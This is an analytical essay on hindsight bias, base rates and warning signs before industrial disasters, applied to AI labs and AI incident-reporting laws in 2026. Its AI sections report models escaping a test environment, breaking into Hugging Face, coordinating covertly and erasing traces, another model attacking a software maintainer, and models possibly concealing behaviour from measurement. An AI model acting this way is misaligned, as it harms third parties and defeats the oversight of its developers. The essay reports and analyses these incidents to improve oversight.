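Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. It estimated that at most 7 to 27 percent of people would make a different decision because of the bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size on a different scale. With an effect that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't.

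Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalog entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found a larger-than-average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians in its main test, and an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled all its comparisons.

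The bias may be worse for disasters than these averages suggest. In Fischhoff's data, the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more people's estimates changed when they heard it had happened. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) cites research showing that the bias also grows with the severity of the harm. Professional training does not reliably prevent the bias. Judges show it when they assess negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

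### What reduces it

Warning people about the bias usually fails if they have already heard the story. In half of the trials in the drawbridge experiment, the judge told students to beware of hindsight and think of other ways things could have gone. Those students blamed the city almost exactly as often as students who didn't get the warning. Conklin had 132 online participants read about either a practical joke that injured an elderly person or a political rally that led to two killings, and warned half of them before they started reading. The warned participants put the likelihood of harm at 42 percent on average, compared with 56 percent for the others. But nobody in that study read the stories without their endings, so some of the difference could be overcorrection.

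Making people explain how events could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a study in which physicians who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias about the correct one. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth take the difficulty as proof that the real outcome was inevitable. For the Camp Fire, two alternatives are that the worn hook broke during a wet week or that it lasted until crews climbed the tower, and in either case few people would have heard of the hook.

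Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, compared several remedies for hindsight bias in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a farmer decides not to pay for flood protection for her workers' housing. Participants thought a flood had been more likely, and blamed her more, if they read that one had killed people. Having them estimate the risk before they learned the outcome reduced the bias somewhat. Having an expert tell them what the risk had been beforehand reduced it most.

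An outcome can also be evidence about the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have no consistent way of treating such evidence. When a nearly new airliner crashes, everyone should think its design more dangerous than before, but it is a mistake to assume that people should have thought so before the crash.

### Lucky escapes

A near miss can produce the opposite error. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers treat a near miss as a success and feel safer afterward, even though only chance prevented a failure. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. People who learn of near misses tend to judge the risk to be lower.

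Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened.

In most startups at Texas City before the 2005 explosion, the liquid in the tower rose past the top of the gauge's range and nothing exploded. The operators could see these startups as proof that overfilling was harmless, though they look like obvious warnings to anyone reading about them after 2005. To judge the danger, the operators needed to know how much room was left in the tower each time, which the gauge could not show.

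Outsiders make a similar mistake when a clean record reassures them. A firm with a 10 percent chance of disaster over a decade will avoid one nine times out of ten, and an ordinary firm with a 0.5 percent chance will almost always avoid one. Ten years without a disaster therefore reduce the odds that a firm is the dangerous kind by only about a tenth.

### Firms with the signs and no disaster

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would have trouble judging how well a warning sign predicts accidents by studying accidents alone. If 80 percent of firms that had disasters had cut maintenance first, the accident reports would be the same whether 20 or 80 percent of other firms had also cut maintenance. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome.

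The remedy is to look for firms that showed the same signs and check what became of them.

Airbus is a fair example of heavy cost-cutting that did not lead to a disaster. In 2007, after expensive delays to its A380, it announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs. Three years later it launched the A320neo, which has had no crashes like those of Boeing's 737 MAX. An Airbus A330 did crash into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its airspeed sensors iced over, but Airbus had designed and delivered that aircraft before the cuts.

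ExxonMobil bought back several times as much stock as BP between the Texas City explosion and the Macondo blowout, but had no comparable disaster in those years. It came close in 2015, when an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of debris near equipment containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. Whether ExxonMobil's heavy buybacks count as a false alarm therefore depends on where that debris happened to land.

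Employees complained about the Boeing 787 for years, but it flew for more than 13 years without a fatal crash. In June 2025, an Air India 787 crashed just after takeoff, killing 260 people. Indian investigators reported the next month that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cutoff position. Their preliminary report did not connect the crash to the manufacturing faults that employees had described. Still, anyone who had listed the 787 as a false alarm in 2024 would have had to reconsider.

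Southern California Edison usually sided with PG&E against fire-safety rules, and its equipment started the Woolsey Fire, which killed three people, on the same day as the Camp Fire. Its resistance to the rules therefore counts as a true alarm. Kenneth Abbott's complaint about BP's Atlantis platform is a clearer example of a false alarm.

Four or five hand-picked cases can't show how often firms with a warning sign go on to have a disaster, and someone could easily sort the cases to suit an argument. A fair test would start with a list of firms, record which had the sign on a given date, and define in advance what would count as a disaster and how long to wait for one.

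### What a sign is worth when disasters are rare

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, five will have a disaster in the next ten years. A warning sign is present at 80 percent of those five and at 20 percent of the rest. An outsider who flags every firm with the sign will catch four of the five disasters but will also flag 199 firms that won't have one. Only about 2 percent of the flagged firms will have a disaster.

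The calculation is shortest using odds. Before anyone looks for the sign, the odds of disaster at any one firm are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. The sign is four times as common at firms that fail as at firms that don't, so its likelihood ratio is four, and finding it raises the odds to 4 to 199. A second, independent sign with the same likelihood ratio multiplies the odds by four again. Fractions of a firm in the table are averages.

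| Firms | Will have a disaster | Will not | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Without the sign | 1 | 796 | 0.1% |
| With the sign | 4 | 199 | 2.0% |
| With two independent signs | 3.2 | 39.8 | 7.4% |
| With three independent signs | 2.6 | 8.0 | 24% |
| With two signs that share a cause | 3.6 | 119.4 | 2.9% |

Even a firm with three good, independent warning signs would probably avoid disaster. An outsider who waited for all three would miss almost half of the disasters.

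A second sign adds much less information when it shares a cause with the first. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which, among firms that already have the first sign, the second appears at 90 percent of those that will fail and 60 percent of those that won't. This could happen if one budget cut caused both late repairs and complaints about them. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the risk rises from 2 percent to 2.9 percent instead of to 7.4 percent.

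The public evidence about these companies often overlapped in this way. Ioannidis, Diamandis and Plebani all objected to Theranos's lack of published data, so their three articles amounted to little more than one sign. In 2018 Moody's, MSCI and the buyers of PG&E's catastrophe bond all knew about the previous year's fires. A reader who counted these as three independent warnings would have been far too confident.

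An 80-to-20 sign is also stronger than most signs in the earlier cases. The leadership problem that BP's auditors found in 28 of 35 business units had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 at best, which would raise a 0.5 percent risk to 0.65 percent. The Lion Air crash was a much stronger sign than the BP finding.

### Could anyone have read the signs in time?

Sociologists have long disagreed about this. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with many interacting parts and little slack will sometimes fail through combinations of faults that nobody had imagined. On this view, a warning becomes clear only after the accident. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had reached a similar conclusion about the attack on Pearl Harbor, in a passage quoted by Fischhoff: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

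Barry Turner, who studied British accident inquiries for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), thought that disasters incubate, often for years. Facts that contradict people's beliefs about a danger accumulate, but different people hold them, or managers explain them away. Andrew Hopkins, the critic of BP's management structure, has applied a similar view to Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at another reactor of the same make, as one later did at Three Mile Island. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging it to give operators clearer instructions, but the operators never got those instructions.

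Turner's evidence came from inquiries into disasters, so he could not say how often such facts accumulate without a disaster following. Perrow's argument is harder to apply to warnings that were already specific before the accident. Staff at Texas City had records of earlier vapor releases from the same system that failed in 2005, and they did not need hindsight to know that a release of flammable vapor could cause an explosion.

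The cases mostly support Turner about insiders and Perrow about outsiders. Public information about BP in 2004 was compatible with dozens of different accidents, or with none. Even an insider's warning can be less exact than it later seems. In 2007, a PG&E engineer wrote that a failure on the Caribou-Palermo line was "imminent", but the line didn't fail until 11 years later.

### When a weak sign is enough

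A 2 percent chance of disaster may justify inspecting a company, even though it is weak grounds for accusing the company of anything. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's rule that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Kamin and Rachlinski built this rule into their experiment.

Losses at Texas City exceeded $1.5 billion. Suppose a disaster at any of the 1,000 imaginary firms would cost that much. A flagged firm has about a 0.2 percent risk of disaster each year, so its expected loss is roughly $3 million a year. Suppose also that a thorough yearly inspection costs $100,000 and prevents one disaster in ten, which is close to the 9 percent reduction in serious injuries that followed OSHA's randomly assigned inspections.

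| Firms inspected | Average saving per firm per year | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the sign | about $300,000 | Yes |
| All 1,000 | $75,000 | No |
| Only those without the sign | about $19,000 | No |

Although 98 percent of the firms it flags are false alarms, the sign is still useful for deciding which firms to inspect. Inspecting every firm would cost more than it saved, but inspecting only the 203 flagged firms would save three times what it cost. Including the value of lives would strengthen the case for every inspection. The sign would not justify closing a refinery for a year, because the closure would cost far more than the $3 million in expected losses it prevented.

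An outsider without inspectors can instead request a record or ask the company a question. Writing down the answer and an estimate of the risk also guards against misremembering them later. But a simple check helps only if it could find the fault. For example, more inspections through binoculars would still have missed PG&E's worn hook.

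## Which of these signs appear at AI labs

No AI lab has yet had a disaster on the scale of Texas City or the Camp Fire, so outsiders can still record the warning signs before anyone knows the outcome. Schedule pressure, earlier accidents and employee warnings have close counterparts at the labs, but the cost-cutting that did so much harm at Texas City mostly does not.

| Sign in the earlier cases | Counterpart | What outsiders can see at AI labs |
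|---|---|---|
| Spending cuts that staff thought unsafe | Partial | No general cuts, but a safety team at OpenAI complained of too little computing power |
| Large payouts to shareholders | None | Anthropic plans no dividends |
| Schedule pressure | Close | Reports of shorter safety testing |
| Earlier accidents and near misses | Close | OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 |
| Citations and fines | None | No agency inspects labs as OSHA inspects refineries |
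| Missing outside evidence | Partial | Outsiders can test released models, but not those a lab keeps to itself |
| Employee warnings | Close | Resignations and an open letter |
| Finance specialists displacing engineers | None | Founders still control Anthropic |
| Share prices and insurance | Partial | Insurers are excluding AI, but without regard to which lab made it |

### Plenty of money, too little computing power

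Cost pressure is hard to find at AI labs because they raise and spend so much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the writer Ed Zitron obtained those for 2025 and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

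| $ billions | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Anthropic, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 60.4 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

Anthropic's net losses are less alarming than they look because they come mostly from an accounting rule. The company had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and it has to record a rise in their value as a loss. Its business brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) noted that the company's cash in June was only about $10 billion less than all the money it had ever raised.

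OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. It therefore depends on investors, and might have to cut safety work if they stopped investing. Its situation differs from that of BP, where managers at the Texas City refinery refused to spend money the company had.

The labs are short of computing power. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and then an operating loss in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Safety researchers need the same machines as the engineers training the next model and the customers paying to use the current one. If a manager refuses the researchers computing time, their safety work goes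 undone, even though the refusal may not save any money.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team studying how to control AI smarter than people. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

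The OpenAI team, like the PG&E engineer who asked for $800,000 in 2007, had asked for something specific and been refused. Outsiders learned of the PG&E request after 13 years and of the OpenAI team's complaint within a year, but they still can't tell how much computing power safety research gets. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it cost to serve its customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Like Boeing's research figure, that total doesn't separate safety research from the rest.

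### How cost pressure could arrive later

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Tully found that the company cannot cancel 70 percent, by value, of the main deals listed in the October filing, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

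Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Even the lower rate is very fast, but Anthropic needs much more growth to meet its commitments. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them, while four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion. Some of the contracts are more flexible. Payments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter, but Fried reports that either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice.

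If sales fell short, Anthropic could not quickly reduce most of its computing bill, so its managers would look for savings elsewhere or push harder to sell. Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies that were short of cash, and Anthropic could become one. Slowing revenue is worth watching as an early sign of cost pressure, though in late 2026 it was not yet evidence of any.

The filing also gives a rough idea of how much revenue a company can lose by enforcing a rule. Between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service, according to Fried. Some outside experts think much of it came from rivals using Claude's answers to train their own models, which is more of a commercial problem than a safety one. Still, anyone at Anthropic who wants to cut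 off such customers has to argue for giving up a lot of revenue.

### Shorter tests and two pauses

The labs compete to release better models every few months. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently been given only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The report is better evidence of schedule pressure than Boeing's countdown clock, because it describes a check that was shortened. But an automated test might cover in a day what once took people a month, so the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

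OpenAI also wrote in the April 2025 version of its safety policy that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would announce the change. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the public could have read that Boeing was racing Airbus, but not that Boeing would adjust a safety requirement because of that competition.

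Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which precautions the company must take as its models become more capable. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if this plan fails. Anthropic was therefore warning that it was close to a threshold it considers dangerous while also giving a competitive reason to cross it.

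OpenAI has stopped work twice. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. A pause lets a lab's rivals gain ground, so it is stronger evidence of the lab's priorities than a statement. Boeing, by contrast, did not stop the Renton line when Ed Pierson asked it to, and it kept delivering the MAX after the Lion Air crash. But both of OpenAI's pauses were short, and both came after its models had broken into another company.

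### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's staff had not directed this and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the break-in on an unauthorized message board. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group.

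OpenAI at first treated the episode as mainly a security problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later concluded that the models had turned to such tactics because they were trying to solve hard tasks. It called the episode the most severe activity of its kind that it had found, and attributed it mainly to a research model used only internally. Outside researchers can test a model once a lab releases it, just as they eventually tested Theranos's blood tests, but no outsider could have bought access to this one.

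In a near miss in late May, OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). BP had similarly let operators at Texas City keep overfilling the tower because doing so had not yet caused an explosion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster. After some flights, engineers found damage to the shuttle's seals that the design did not allow for. Because each shuttle came back safely, they came to regard the damage as acceptable, and each launch made the next easier to approve. Nobody had to break a rule or act in bad faith. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that the dangers it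 describes at AI labs are no longer hypothetical.

The comparison is reasonable, but NASA's engineers had years of flights to get used to damaged seals, while OpenAI's staff had about two months and may simply have misjudged what they saw in May. OpenAI also identified those signals in hindsight.

Outsiders could not have used the May signals, because they were internal until OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on August 26. The break-in itself is now a public warning about OpenAI's later models, just as the Lion Air crash was one about the rest of the MAX fleet. The MAX kept flying with the same software, whereas OpenAI says it has changed its safeguards. But the lapse that led to the September pause came less than a month after the report, which is a reason to doubt that the first round of fixes was enough.

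In a similar incident the same month, another lab's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, but newer Claude models attacked less often. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would not have used it under those conditions.

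Two such incidents at two labs are more worrying than one because they suggest that the problem comes from how developers train these models, not from one company's carelessness. For the same reason, they do little to show which lab is the most dangerous. Both incidents are much more relevant to what people fear from AI than BP's refinery citations were to an oil well. In each, a model took harmful action against a third party without anyone telling it to, and a more capable model could cause a catastrophe by doing the same.

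### What employees have said in public

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They asked the labs not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticizing the company over risks, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

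Departing OpenAI employees had reason to worry about reprisals. Until May 2024, under the company's exit agreements, they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticize it. After the news site Vox reported on these terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Theranos used lawyers to keep former employees quiet, and OpenAI's terms could have had the same effect at lower cost. Employees at a lab whose shares are rising also have money to lose by speaking out, even if nobody threatens them.

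Several people spoke anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly in building AI as capable as people. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Barkett and colleagues want researchers to compare such accounts with changes in the labs' safety policies, because several describe standards slipping as successive releases went well.

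At Boeing, BP and PG&E, most employees who gave warnings gave them to a manager, and the public found out after the disaster. Employees at AI labs have published their warnings beforehand, which makes this sign far easier to see. But most of the public warnings are about priorities. Nobody reading them in 2024 could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face two years later, just as nobody could have predicted the MCAS failures from the Boeing engineers' strike in 2000. Staff have also left Anthropic and xAI over safety, so a resignation is better evidence about the industry than about any one lab.

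### Founders, shareholders and insurers

Finance specialists have not displaced the researchers who started Anthropic. A company owned by its seven founders will hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake and are supposed to help the company balance profit against the public good. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left these terms unchanged.

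The arrangement makes it hard for shareholders to demand payouts like Boeing's. It also makes the founders hard to remove if their judgment fails, as Elizabeth Holmes was at Theranos because she controlled the votes. The trust is supposed to check the founders' power, but Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. OpenAI's experience is a reason to be cautious about any such check. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

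Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, above the expected range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. It had just warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Their willingness to buy at that price is not evidence that the danger is small. The share price can't reflect the risk that AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to collect on a bet against Anthropic.

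As a listed company, Anthropic will now face analysts' forecasts every quarter. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that only just met such forecasts, so an outsider could start watching for quarters in which Anthropic does the same. It is less obvious what to compare those quarters with, because AI labs have no equivalent of OSHA's injury rate.

The evidence from insurance is a little more informative. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative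 AI.

Outsiders can infer from an exclusion that an insurer considers a risk too large or too uncertain to cover at an ordinary price. Unlike PG&E's catastrophe bond, which quantified the fire risk from one company, these exclusions don't quantify any risk. They also apply mainly to businesses that use AI, regardless of which lab made it.

### Two attempts to learn from earlier disasters

Barkett and colleagues compared AI labs with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They looked for four mechanisms that accident research has linked to the normalization of deviance.

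| Mechanism | Main earlier case | Evidence about AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Challenger | Labs compete with each other, and the United States with China |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger | Labs treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy, when information gets stuck between departments | Three Mile Island | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
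| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX | Labs write and enforce their own safety policies |

The first mechanism matters most when it reverses the burden of proof. Before Challenger's last flight, the engineers who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues propose that a lab should need positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and that the people who can halt a release should not report to the people who want to ship it. The same rule might have stopped OpenAI's evaluation in May if it had applied to internal tests.

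The fourth mechanism fits AI labs less well. The FAA gradually handed Boeing checks it had once done itself, but AI labs have never had an independent regulator of that kind whose oversight could weaken. The MAX is also an odd example of normalized deviance, because it crashed too soon after entering service to have a long record of harmless faults. The unit startups at BP's Texas City refinery would have been a better example.

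Barkett and colleagues cite a review that found these mechanisms in all five industries it examined, across 33 studies. They take this as a sign that any organization managing risk under competition will have them. If so, many companies that never have a disaster must have them too, and finding them at an AI lab would hardly change the estimated odds of a disaster there. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure, and that the evidence could fit either labs that are drifting or labs that are learning.

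The timing and direction of changes to a lab's safety policy may show whether the lab is learning or drifting. A lab that is learning should change its policy after new findings about danger and mostly make it stricter, while a drifting lab should change it after a rival's release and mostly make it looser. The labs publish their policies, so anyone could check this. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals would count as drift, and its pauses probably as learning.

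In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) start from a similar set of disasters but reach a different view of what to worry about. AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model classifies things. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers, incentives and users, so a model can score well on every test and still do harm. They want AI developers to unlearn habits such as permanent rush, a culture of "no bad news" and safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

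One health care model relied on a misleading measure, much as BP relied on injury rates. The model chose which patients should get extra help, using the cost of their past care to estimate how sick they were. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients because they had received less care, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed it because they measured spending, which was convenient, instead of illness.

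Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself and think it distracts from harm in systems people already use. The Hugging Face break-in poses a difficulty for that position, since the models did something nobody had asked for. But it also supports their main argument, because how far the models got depended on the people running the test, who saw an early warning sign and continued.

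They also write that the risks behind past disasters were well known beforehand but organizations failed to act on them. That was true of the faulty gauge at Texas City, but not of PG&E's worn hook, which nobody had climbed up to see.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI labs disclose some of their own failures. OpenAI publishes a page on its models' effects on other organizations, with entries for July, August and September 2026. METR's report appeared about five weeks after news of the break-in. By comparison, the outside panel on BP's refineries took almost two years to report, and Boeing had references to MCAS removed from the pilots' manual.

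The companies still choose what to disclose. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning, while METR's report quotes the models directly. The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 also protect the company, because investors who have read about a risk will find it harder to sue over it later. But the filing contains at least one admission that BP would probably have kept internal. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline" as the models get better at concealing what they are doing.

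This openness makes it harder to compare labs by their incident counts. A lab that investigates its own models and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, much as BP's valve checks at Toledo gave OSHA more to cite. An outsider should pay more attention to what a lab changed after an incident than to how many incidents it has reported.

The labs have also said that the industry should move more carefully. Anthropic has proposed pacing the development of the most advanced models, although Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that the company will do little of this unless its rivals do too. The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Boeing never suggested that it and Airbus should both slow down. A lab that makes such a proposal gives up nothing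 until others accept it, so the proposals are weak evidence of caution, but better evidence that people inside the labs think the current pace is dangerous.

Nobody can yet say which of these signs matter. There are only a handful of leading labs, and most of the signs appear at several of them, so labs can't be compared the way mines or OSHA workplaces were. Following one lab over time is more practical. If OpenAI's models keep getting out of their test environments after each round of fixes, that would be a worse sign than the July break-in alone.

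## What regulated industries must reveal and AI labs need not

AI labs usually decide whether outsiders hear about their incidents. Refineries, like other American employers, must report a death at work to OSHA within eight hours, and airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of a crash immediately. Since January 2026 some AI labs have also had to report serious incidents, but to officials who keep most of the details confidential.

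### Incident reports

Under California's SB 53, a developer "shall report any critical safety incident" involving its most advanced models, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline, "within seventy-two hours from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred," but it does not take effect until January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

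The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay." The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sets the deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) says that companies that refuse, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

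| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cyberattack, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
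| Who gets the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public gets | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2028 | The code does not require labs to publish incident reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

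Both states apply their fines and some duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine, 3 percent of yearly revenue, is more serious because it would be about $2 billion at that rate.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it requires "materially increased catastrophic risk" and leaves out tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents tried to erase traces of what they had done, according to *The people building the most powerful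 AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026), but lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported it by requesting the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe, though the AI Act may not have required one, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The requirement is in doubt partly because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and OpenAI blamed the break-in mainly on a research model. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the episode from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business newspaper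 Yicai.

Near misses are even easier to keep private. Under the code, labs need to provide data on them only as part of a report on a serious incident, so what OpenAI saw in May, when models were escaping their test environment, would probably not have required a report by itself.

The yearly summaries could still give outsiders a count of incidents across the industry, which they now lack. The count won't identify the labs, and it will depend on how each lab interprets the definition.

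### Inspectors and published findings

OSHA can send inspectors into a refinery, and anyone can request the citations they write. The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Office, which since August 2, 2026 has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman told reporters in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." By mid-October, the incidents at the labs had become the first test of these powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

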